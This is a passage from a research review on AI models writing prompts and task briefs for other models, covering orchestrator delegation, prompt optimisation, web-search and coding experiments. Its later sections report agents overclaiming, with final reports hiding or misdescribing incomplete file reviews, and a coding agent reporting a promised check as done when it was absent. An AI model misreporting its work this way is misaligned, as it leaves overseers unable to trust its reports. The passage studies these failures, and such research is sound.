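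In Caulfield's clearest case, Claude wrote 200 short prompts for tagging films in a database by the directors they resemble, one prompt for each director. Caulfield had asked it to keep the prompts very general. For Chris Columbus, the director of *Home Alone* and *Mrs. Doubtfire*, Claude added a description that included "warm, sentimental mainstream family entertainment", plucky children, harried parents and cosy suburban or holiday settings. With this prompt, the classifier tagged about one film in ten, from six continents and 120 years. Caulfield then asked Claude whether it could make any defensible case that each tagged film resembled Columbus's work, and Claude said no for two out of three.

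The description was far too loose as a test for inclusion, because thousands of films are warm and sentimental, though it would have worked as search terms for finding candidates. Caulfield says that asking only "Is this film reminiscent of the films of [director]?" gives better results. That question lets the receiving model use all its information about the director, while the description directs it to a few traits.

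This is one practitioner's observation, not an experiment. Caulfield gives no figures for the bare question, and a model did the rechecking. The database leans towards recent films, and the tags were meant to be loose. The recheck is still informative because most of the tagged films failed even a very lenient test. It is stronger evidence that the prompt was bad than that Caulfield's explanation is right. Caulfield inferred the confusion between contract and working notes from the results, but a model that described the director carelessly could have produced the same prompt.

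In a forum thread titled *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a user of Cursor, a programming product, complained about an orchestrator that elaborates in much the same way. The user had typed a one-line message telling a subagent that the work looked great and that it should now open pull requests (proposals to merge new code) "for all of these changes". The orchestrator expanded this into a long brief with lists of files, a branch name marked "likely", outdated task lists and a template for the pull request descriptions, although the subagent already had the team's own rules for writing them. According to the user, such rewriting confuses subagents and makes them fail or ignore their original instructions.

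The reply in the thread was that the orchestrator was following instructions. Cursor tells it to "provide a highly detailed task description with all necessary context", because the subagent cannot see the user's message. The user wanted the request passed on unchanged, but that would not have been enough either, because a subagent with an empty conversation cannot know what "these changes" are. It also needed an accurate list of the changed files, but not a second set of rules for descriptions. The orchestrator could have quoted the request word for word and added only the list, much as the template in *AOrchestra* includes the user's question. Nobody in the thread compares results with and without the rewriting, so the thread is better evidence that orchestrators rewrite requests than of how much harm the rewriting does.

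### Prompts that models write and then test

In all these cases, the model wrote its instructions once and another model used them. Models do much better when a program tests their drafts, a technique known as automatic prompt optimisation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It needs a set of example tasks and a way to score the results, and works as follows:

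1. The program splits the examples into a set to learn from and a set for comparing prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the comparison set.
2. It chooses a prompt to improve. For each comparison example it finds the prompts with the highest score, then drops any prompt that another one matches or beats throughout. It draws at random from those left, favouring prompts that lead on more examples.
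3. It runs the chosen prompt on a few of the learning examples. It records the model's reasoning, tool calls and output, together with the score and any explanation for it, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A model reads the prompt and these records, looks for the causes of the failures and writes a revised prompt.
5. The program runs the revised prompt on the same few examples. If the average score has not improved, the program discards the revision. Otherwise it scores the revision on the comparison set and adds it to the pool.
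6. When the budget of runs is used up, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

The second step keeps the search from getting stuck. A prompt that is mediocre overall may contain the only good approach to a few examples, and a program that always revised the best overall prompt would lose that approach. On four tests with the model Qwen3-8B, always choosing the best overall prompt raised the average score by 6.05 points, while GEPA's selection method raised it by 12.44.

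One of the tests uses a system that answers questions by searching twice. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-sentence instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. A model wrote the final prompt, which has instructions to look for what the first search missed. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. With the final prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 on this test and from 53.0 to 65.2 on average over six tests. On one of the six, which involves delegating a request without exposing private details, the score rose from 78.6 to 94.5.

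GEPA's prompts elaborate on the original request at least as much as the Columbus prompt did but, unlike that prompt, they include only revisions that raised the score on some examples. The results are also evidence that models can write for other models. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues developed entirely with Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, which was most of the gain achieved with prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

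They also ran the method in reverse, searching for a prompt that contained all the necessary information but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt they found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its replies with the literal placeholder for the answer instead of an answer. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, and an ordinary brief with some clutter will do far less damage. But the result makes the Cursor user's complaint more plausible, since it shows that irrelevant additions can ruin an otherwise complete prompt.

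The later *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to skills. A model reads scored runs and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements in a single guide. The program keeps an edit only if it raises the score on held-out examples. In all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and product tested, the resulting guides were best or tied for best against competitors that included guides written by people, guides a model wrote in one attempt, and guides produced by GEPA. This is the most direct comparison available of guides written by models and by people, and the model's guides do better once it can test its edits. People might also write better guides if they had the same scores to learn from.

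GEPA sometimes does better than SkillOpt, as it did on a mathematics test in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a prompt improved by hand gained two points, too few to rule out chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from learning the test's answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals. The original prompt lacked this information and the feedback supplied it, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of better writing from that of better information.

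Optimisation can also fit a prompt too closely to its examples. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which tested agents on command-line tasks, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first group of tasks and to 195 after the second. Much of the new text covered lessons from individual tasks, and the 103-line prompt made results worse on new tasks.

### Feedback before use

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They used one agent, Codex with GPT-5, on simulated office tasks and changed how a model produced the guides:

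| How the model produced the guides | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| No guides | 16.9% |
| From the instructions of the task at hand | 17.6% |
| In one attempt | 11.5% |
| Revised on its own feedback, one task at a time | 12.8% |
| Revised on its own feedback, many tasks together | 16.2% |
| From records of earlier runs and their results | 20.0% |
| With a "skill creator" that revises after runs | 20.9% |
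| Revised on a teacher's feedback, many tasks together | 22.1% |

Guides written in one attempt made results worse, and having the model criticize its own guides helped little. Only guides informed by the results of real runs or by an outside judge were clearly better than having no guide. The differences among the best guides are modest, given that repeated measurements varied by up to three points. Ke and colleagues also report elsewhere that Codex with GPT-5 read none of the skills it was offered, a puzzle similar to the one in *SkillsBench*.

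A model's first draft of a guide can help. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same methods on 20 tasks, and all of them, including a single attempt, beat having no guide. Stronger models did not consistently write better guides, and Gloaguen and colleagues likewise found that stronger models did not reliably write better guidance files. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that collections of skills with a real check on new entries usually outperform those that accept whatever an agent proposes.

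Feedback also explains why Willison and Caulfield could judge prompts by the same family of models so differently. Nobody tested the brief that Willison praised before the subagent received it, but each search immediately showed the subagent whether it had found the code. The Columbus prompt had no such check. The classifier applied it to the whole database, and a film wrongly tagged as warm and sentimental produces no error message. A commenter on Caulfield's essay suggests running a prompt and examining the output before asking the model for improvements, so that it can respond to actual failures.

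An orchestrator can rarely do this as thoroughly as GEPA, which used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per test with Qwen3-8B, because most briefs are for a single job. Developers can justify that much testing for text that many jobs share, such as the fixed prompt for a type of subagent or Cursor's instruction to write highly detailed briefs. For a brief that will be applied many times, a small trial may be enough. If Caulfield had tried the Columbus prompt on 50 films, the model would probably have tagged about five, and a glance at them would have shown that most did not belong.

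## Experiments on delegated web search

Web search is a good setting for studying briefs written for a single job, because an experimenter can know the right answers and read every message between the two models. Stojanovska and colleagues ran a very simple version of the comparison. Each request was for a few separate facts, so an orchestrator could assign one fact to each subagent, and no subagent had to wait for another or adapt its work to another's.

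### A few facts, with and without subagents

Each request asks for the release years of five books, the ages at which up to three Nobel laureates won their prize, the growth in gross domestic product (GDP) of four countries, or the launch years of four products that won a design award. Some requests concern 2014 to 2021, which all the models could have learned about in training. Others concern 2025 or 2026 and ask for facts from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends.

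Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) and Qwen3-30B each answered the requests in four setups:

- With no tools, the model answers from memory.
- As a single agent, the model can search the web and open pages.
- Under forced delegation, the orchestrator cannot search. Its instructions are to break the request into self-contained parts, answer none of them itself, and send each to a subagent. The subagent is the same model with a fresh context and the search tools.
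- Under optional delegation, the orchestrator may answer a part itself if it knows the answer.

For a request with n items, the single agent could search 2n times and open 3n pages. An orchestrator could call 2n subagents, each with two searches and three page visits. For five books, delegation allowed up to 20 searches and the single agent 10, so the delegated setups did not lack compute, but their budget was less flexible. A single agent that settled four books with one search each had six searches left for the fifth, while a subagent with a difficult book had two.

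Average accuracy was as follows:

| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The single agent did almost as well on recent facts as on older ones, so the search tool could find the recent facts. Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores by about ten points on recent ones.

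More than half of the average loss from forced delegation after the cutoff came from two GPT-5 results. On recent GDP questions, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On recent books, forced delegation lowered its score from 0.91 to 0.60. Without these two results, forced delegation trails the single agent by about four points.

Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question type and period, better in 10 and equally well in one. If delegation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. This is only modest evidence that delegation hurts in general, though there is strong evidence that it hurt GPT-5 on recent facts.

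Forced delegation did improve some results. Qwen scored higher with it in six of its eight combinations, by as much as 25 points on recent products. Qwen was the weakest single agent on books, GDP and Nobel Prizes, and perhaps it did better when each context held only one item. Claude rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on recent GDP questions, which could easily be chance, and from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products, which is less likely to be.

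Letting orchestrators choose when to delegate did not prevent the losses. When given this choice, they answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For *The Room on Rue Amélie*, gpt-oss gave the wrong author and the year 2021 from memory. When forced to delegate, it found the correct year, 2018.

### How a novel became a song

The book requests were open to misreading. Stojanovska and colleagues quote one that begins "Determine the release year for each of the following" and then lists titles. It evidently did not say the titles were books, because the researchers counted the word "book" in a brief as an addition.

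A model compared each brief with the user's request and picked out the details the brief had added. The most common were the medium (book, film or song) and the author. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named a medium in up to 98% of its briefs for older books. The next table shows how often these added details were right. For single agents, it covers the first search query about each book.

| Model and setup | Older books | 2026 books |
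| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, single agent | 91% | 63% |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 93% | 6% |
| gpt-oss, single agent | 58% | 28% |
| gpt-oss, forced delegation | 58% | 21% |

GPT-5 added useful facts when it knew a title, but when it didn't, it added the medium of something else with the same name. One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's brief asked for the first public release of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song. The reply gave the orchestrator no sign of the mistake, because the subagent had answered the question it received.

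The gpt-oss figures help explain why such a guess matters more in a brief than in a search query. Gpt-oss guessed the medium of recent books almost as badly as a single agent as it did when delegating, yet it found the right year for 85% of them as a single agent and 62% under forced delegation. A single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel still has the user's request in its context and can check that the request didn't mention a film, whereas a subagent receives the film as part of its task. The comparison is imperfect because orchestrators also added details more often than single agents did, but it supports Caulfield's view that a harmless working guess becomes harmful when a model writes it into instructions.

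The receiving model can also be at fault. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 prompted its subagent to find "the most notable film or short film" with exactly that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that answer to the user. A more careful subagent would have reported that the only good match was a book.

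The setup encouraged these errors. The orchestrator did not know the recent books and could not look them up, but had instructions to make every part self-contained. Cursor's instruction to include "all necessary context" similarly encourages a model to make up details it does not have. Clearer writing would not have helped, because GPT-5's brief about the song was already clear.

### Failures the orchestrator never sees

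Websites often refuse automated visitors. Single agents were refused (error code 403) on 13% of their attempts to open a page, compared with 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. On items where this happened, single agents still gave the right answer 73% of the time, versus 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

The subagent that failed to report a blocked page, so that its orchestrator kept repeating the request, was working on a GDP task. It had been instructed to use the World Bank's website, which did not allow automated access. A single agent that is blocked while researching one country can avoid the site for the other three, but each subagent has to discover the block for itself and uses one of its three page visits to do so.

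The 19-point gap on these items is about twice the general gap on recent facts, as expected if hidden refusals lowered accuracy further. This does not prove that the refusals caused the lower accuracy, because the affected items differed between setups and some may have been harder.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested the explanation by telling subagents to report the address of every page they could not open. On recent GDP questions, GPT-5 improved from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation, but gpt-oss fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62, respectively. With only 30 requests in each condition, changes of this size could be due to chance. Even if GPT-5's improvement is real, it recovers only nine of the 54 points lost under forced delegation. One reason may be that an orchestrator without search tools can do little about an unopened page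 except send another subagent.

### Asking again after a correct answer

After receiving an answer, orchestrators delegated the same task again for 6.6% of tasks on older facts and 8.6% of tasks on recent ones. The rates were similar when the subagent's answer was correct, at 6.4% and 8.8%, so a repeated request did not indicate that the answer was wrong. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks about older GDP figures. It scored at least 0.97 on those questions in both delegated setups, so most of that repetition cannot have helped much.

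Orchestrators also openly doubted or rejected about 3% of answers, but almost never correct ones. In one exception, the subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, gpt-oss, put the year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." It had received only the subagent's final answer, without the search results, so it had no evidence for choosing between the two dates.

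Models also repeated queries within searches. In 9% of 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item, the second query only reworded the first, such as "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" followed by "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Delegation raised the share from 8% to 19% for GPT-5, while the other models repeated themselves about equally often with and without delegation. Telling the models not to repeat equivalent searches barely helped. In a test on the book questions, repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

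Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would prevent false details but also remove helpful ones. For the 2016 book *Sebring*, an orchestrator named the author, Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right work. A brief could instead quote the user's request and mark everything else as a guess, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this. Such a brief would not have told a subagent that *The Night We Met* was a novel, but it would have given the subagent a reason to check.

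### How far the results extend

The experiment is small, with 25 countries in the recent GDP questions and 20 products in the recent product questions, and each country or product appears in several requests. The orchestrator and subagents always used the same model, so the results don't show whether a stronger orchestrator would write better briefs for a weaker subagent.

All four models are also more than a year old. Claude Opus 5 has a later knowledge cutoff than any of them, May 2026 according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so it might recognise some titles that GPT-5 could not. The problem would remain for newer facts, because people often search for things that happened after a model's training.

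The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. Each subagent had to find only one fact, so overly broad tasks cannot explain the failures. But five such lookups may not strain a single agent's context, and relieving that strain is one of the main reasons to delegate. A fair test of that benefit needs larger searches.

### Larger searches

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested delegation on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that each ask an agent to fill a table with the same details about many things. It scored the cells of each table using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the agent finds most of the required cells and gets most of its entries right. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 20.1 as a single agent and 31.2 with subagents. After training for the task, the single-agent version scored 28.1 and the version with subagents 40.0.

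Xu and colleagues' orchestrator had no search tools, as in forced delegation, so lacking them does not by itself make an orchestrator fail. The size of the task seems to matter more. On seven sets of ordinary questions with short answers, subagents raised the untrained model's average only from 48.3 to 51.3, and the trained model with subagents led the trained single agent by two points. On Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, the trained single agent scored higher, 58.8 to 56.1.

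The systems with subagents could search much more, but this is probably not the only reason for their lead, because when Xu and colleagues let the single agent take more turns, its score soon levelled off. They attribute this to its limited context. The untrained model's score began to fall at ten subagents, probably because the orchestrator could not reconcile conflicting reports. With training, the score kept rising up to ten.

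Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSwarm*, compared a single agent with six systems that delegate, including their own. All seven used the model GLM-4.5 and the same web tools. The first column below is accuracy on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers take many steps to find. The second is the cell score on the English half of WideSearch.

| System | Hard-to-find facts | Large tables |
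| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| ROMA | 42.5 | 67.2 |
| Flash-Searcher | 54.0 | 68.7 |
| InfoSeeker | 59.5 | 71.9 |
| Table-as-Search | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| Swarm-Agent | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| WebSwarm | 68.0 | 74.4 |

Every system beat the single agent on tables. On hard-to-find facts, the results ranged from eight points worse to 17.5 points better, so the way a system delegates matters a lot there. A question with a chain of clues is often harder to divide than a table, which splits naturally into rows, because the second search depends on what the first one finds. ROMA, the one system that did worse, breaks a task into a tree of smaller tasks and combines the answers. For questions with a chain of clues, WebSwarm instead runs one searcher after another and uses separate agents to check each candidate answer.

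These comparisons do not control for effort. The delegating systems generally made more tool calls than the single agent, and WebSwarm averaged 137 per table. Song and colleagues also report that WebSwarm's advantage is greatest on hard questions, where it solved 35.7% and the single agent solved none. But they defined hard questions as those the single agent had failed in all three attempts, so its score of zero follows from the definition. It might have solved some of them on a fourth attempt.

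Two parts of WebSwarm deal with the kind of isolation that hurt the GDP searches. When many subagents have similar tasks, the system runs two of them first as scouts. It then gives the others notes drawn from the scouts' work, covering useful queries, reliable sources and failed approaches. Without these notes, the table score fell from 74.4 to 71.2. This is better evidence for sharing failures than the mixed results from asking subagents to report blocked pages, though the notes cover more than failures.

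The other part is an agent that looks at how information is arranged on the web before the orchestrator divides the work. If one page lists everything, the orchestrator doesn't need a subagent for each row. Removing this agent left the score almost unchanged, at 74.9, but raised the average number of tool calls from 137 to 240.

### Better briefs and checkable reports

In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what good instructions add. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts. The model scored 47.7 working alone, 50.0 with a tool for starting subagents and only a description of the tool's inputs, and 57.7 with full instructions on how to delegate.

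The full instructions tell the orchestrator to write each brief as if to a new colleague joining the investigation. The brief has to explain why the task matters, what the orchestrator has already established, what remains uncertain and which directions have failed. Lan and colleagues observed that subagents given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the orchestrator had already confirmed.

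Subagents must also attach a web address to every important conclusion. The orchestrator keeps its own search tools, and in the version that Lan and colleagues later trained, it used them largely to open the pages its subagents had cited. An orchestrator with these tools could have settled the date of *A Gathering of Shadows* by checking the source. The full instructions improved the briefs, but they also changed the reports and made the model delegate more often, so the 7.7-point difference between the bare tool and the full instructions cannot be attributed to better briefs alone.

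The designs differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Typical task | Can the orchestrator search? | What subagents receive | Change from single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stojanovska and colleagues, forced delegation | One to five separate facts | No | A self-contained question | −9 on recent facts |
| Xu and colleagues, untrained model | A large table | No | A subtask with guidance | +11 |
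| Song and colleagues, WebSwarm | A large table | A separate agent looks first | A goal, a search method and notes from scouts | +10 |
| Lan and colleagues, full instructions | One hard question | Yes | The purpose, findings so far and failed attempts | +10 |

The three positive results all come from long searches, and two of them come from systems whose subagents receive much more than a question. No experiment varies only one of these features, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. The table result from Xu and colleagues suggests that a long task alone can be enough for a positive result, at least with a small model.

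Some of the gain may come from a cleaner context rather than from dividing the work. Lan and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on transcripts of good delegation, which raised its BrowseComp score from 43.4 to 68.1. Another model of the same size, MiroThinker-1.7-mini, scored 67.9 by managing its context in other ways. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models were trained differently, but Lan and colleagues also describe their method as one model managing its own context. With delegation switched off, their trained model still scored 52.0 on the 200-question set, compared with 43.5 for the original, so learning to delegate had evidently also taught it to organise a search.

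### Stronger and newer models

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which covered 260 configurations of tool-using agents on six benchmarks. Using several agents helped less as the single agent's score rose, and hurt once that score passed about 45%. Qwen's gains on GDP questions, where it scored 0.30 and 0.39 alone, fit this pattern. But GLM-4.5 gained 17.5 points from a starting score of 50.5, so the 45% threshold cannot apply to web search in general.

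Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, also improved with delegation. Anthropic reports that it scored 83.7% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 86.6% with several agents. The gain is small, but a score of 83.7% leaves little room to improve. Delegation can therefore still help a capable model on long searches, although the theoretical argument about information lost in a brief would favour a single agent that used its context perfectly.

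Newer models still conceal gaps in their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families on a related task: reviewing a collection of files for problems. In 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the share of runs in which the agents opened every file, and the increase was clear for five of the six models. This supports Anthropic's claim that working in parallel makes agents more thorough.

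When a review with subagents remained incomplete, however, the final report failed to disclose this in 83 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The reports explicitly described about half of these incomplete reviews as complete. GPT-5.6 models did not disclose almost all such gaps even when they worked alone, so isolation cannot be the whole explanation. For the Claude models, incomplete reviews were misleading more often with subagents than without, possibly because information about unread files was lost when subagents reported back, or because the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to miss.

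The concealment matters because Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. In their main experiment, where agents could choose whether to delegate, runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. The software around the agents already has a log of tool calls, and could use it to give the orchestrator a list of files or pages that a subagent failed to open. The list would take very few tokens and wouldn't rely on any agent's report.

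## Experiments on code written against interfaces that do not exist

Code fails when it calls something that does not exist. A model can write such a call because it misremembers a library, its instructions contain a false name, or another agent has not yet written the code. Researchers have measured all three causes, though mostly in experiments without an orchestrator.

### Packages and functions that models make up

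Most programs depend on packages, which are software that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Invented packages are easy to detect because a program can look up their names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) checked the package names in 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

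Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts, about 40,000 of them, to five newer models in April 2026. These shares of the packages they mentioned did not exist:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
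| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model here, does about as well as the commercial ones. Commercial models have improved little, if at all, since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo already had a rate of 3.6%. Churilov removed some false alarms from the newer models' results that the 2024 count probably included, such as correct code in which a module's name differs from its package's. Before these corrections, the newer models' rates were 4.6 to 6.1%.

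About half of the prompts were questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest. The five models invented 2 to 3% of the packages they named in response to the Stack Overflow questions and about 5% in response to the model-written prompts. The two sets of prompts ask for different things, so this gap doesn't establish that models write worse requests. Churilov suspects that the model-written prompts stray further from the topics in the training data.

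All five models invented the same 104 names, so a reviewer that runs on a different model may not notice the mistake. An invented package can install successfully, because anyone can register an unused name and upload malware under it. About 1% of the names in Churilov's study became real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

Very small models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages in their code. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%. An orchestrator that gives programming to a very small model to save money should therefore supply the package names itself, if it can check them.

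Models also make mistakes about the functions inside real packages. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 releases of the popular Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared their scores on functions that had stayed the same in every release with their scores on functions that developers had added, removed or changed. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4.

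The gap was widest for the most recent releases, and the models' training cutoffs did not explain it. According to Cipollone and colleagues, training mixes text about all versions of a library, so models fall back on names that work in most versions. If a function changed last year, the training data contains few examples of the new form and many of the old one. Rare libraries presumably also have few examples, although this test covered only very common libraries. The shortage is most extreme for a function that another subagent has just written, because no training data includes it.

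Stating the library's version in the prompt did not help. Adding a description of the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but this probably overstates the value of documentation, because the description also told the model which function the programmer wanted, and in many of the errors the model had used a real function that did something else.

Cipollone and colleagues gave the models no tools, whereas a coding agent can check the installed library. They argue that an agent does so only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and a model that doesn't know a function has changed has no reason to check. Records of agents at work suggest this problem is common. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzes 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. The most common cause of the decisive error, found in 30.7% of the runs, was an unverified false assumption about the task or the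 environment, though that category covers much more than interfaces.

### A false name in the request

In delegated work, the brief itself may name an interface that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil, often because they named something that does not exist. The models pointed out the problem or declined in 31% of responses to the impossible requests, and wrote code with no real basis in 54%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that were possible.

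One request asked for code that uses dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly an npm package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, supplied an installation command, sample code, a set of options and a security tip, all for a package that does not exist. Of the 17 models, 16 fell for this request. The results depended heavily on what the request named:

| Name in the request | Responses that relied on something nonexistent |
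| --- | --- |
| Invented npm package | 94% |
| Invented Rust package | 87% |
| Invented C header file | 76% |
| Invented Go or PyPI package | 63% |
| Invented Java interface | 33% |
| Misspelt name of a real package | 14% |

A model can correct a misspelled name because it resembles a real one, but an invented name that follows the usual pattern gives no such clue. Larger models were not much better at spotting invented names. For invented npm and Rust packages, the four smallest models failed every time and the five largest failed 85% of the time.

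The tone of the request also mattered. Models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests phrased as a task for internal documentation and 63% of those about modernising a service, but for only 43 or 44% of those phrased as a learner's question or a quick query. Each request was written in only one tone, so differences between the requests themselves could explain part of the gap, but the tones ranked in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.

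If an orchestrator misremembers an interface, its brief will probably contain a plausible, correctly spelt name and present the work as already decided. The models objected least under those conditions. But applying this result to briefs is an inference, because no model in the experiment wrote a brief for another. The models also answered only once and had no tools, whereas a subagent with a command line would usually see the installation fail. And if the orchestrator gets a well-known name only slightly wrong, the subagent will often correct it.

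In 19% of the baseless responses, the model warned that the request might be impossible or refer to something that doesn't exist, but wrote the code anyway. An orchestrator that receives only a short summary could easily miss such a warning.

### False instructions in a real project

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested agents that could check what they were told, using three outdated lines from the guidance files of real projects. One was a test command for pyflow, a program that analyzes code. Pyflow's developers had moved the tests to another folder in July 2026, but the file still pointed to the old one. In 732 runs, two models fixed bugs in the three projects with the outdated line, a corrected line, or no line.

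The agents ran pyflow's outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed the bug anyway, because the project itself contradicted the instruction and they could search for the right folder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about a third more tool calls with the outdated command than with the correct one, roughly two more per run. Deleting the line did not reduce the number of calls, because the model then had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no such increase in the other two projects.

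More worryingly, in 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Agents often passed the command's output through another program to shorten it, and the computer then reported success because that second program had worked. No agent in any run corrected the guidance file, so the next agent would meet the same error. Similarly, if an orchestrator copied a false path into ten briefs, each subagent would have to discover the mistake separately.

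A false rule about how to write code may not cause an error, as a false path does. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the guidance files of 40 projects prescribed different conventions from those in the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the files in 90.1% of the choices. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of obedience partly to the products' design. Claude Code introduces the guidance file with "you MUST follow them exactly as written", while the agent sees the code only if it opens it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, adding one sentence that told agents to prioritize the existing code reversed the result. An orchestrator could put the same sentence in its briefs.

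Software can also check names without relying on the agent's judgement. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a tool that works out what each proposed command requires, such as a module, function or path, and checks that it exists before the command runs. This would catch the outdated test folder but not a false convention, and it can't confirm the name of a function that another agent hasn't written yet.

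### Two agents changing the same program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose work depended on each other's unfinished code. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and each involves adding two features to the same program, such as making images editable when the program saves them and adding a backup to the same saving process. The researchers had written a joint solution for each group of features, so they knew the features were compatible.

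Each agent received the description of one feature and worked on its own copy of the program. It could message the other agent at any time but couldn't see its code. When both had finished, the researchers merged their changes, using a small model to settle trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent received both descriptions and implemented both features itself.

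Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Letting agents exchange messages did not significantly improve success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. It did reduce merge conflicts, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent's first message contained a plan and in 51.5% of other runs. But two sets of changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. In one case, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

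Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner could not check. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged program did not contain it.
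- In 26%, communication broke down, for instance because nobody answered a direct question.

In the largest group, one agent had sent the information and the receiving agent failed to use it. Better wording alone seems unlikely to fix this, and Khatua and colleagues found that optimising the prompts helped only slightly. They recommend that agents paste the exact definition of a function into their messages and test the combined code before declaring it safe.

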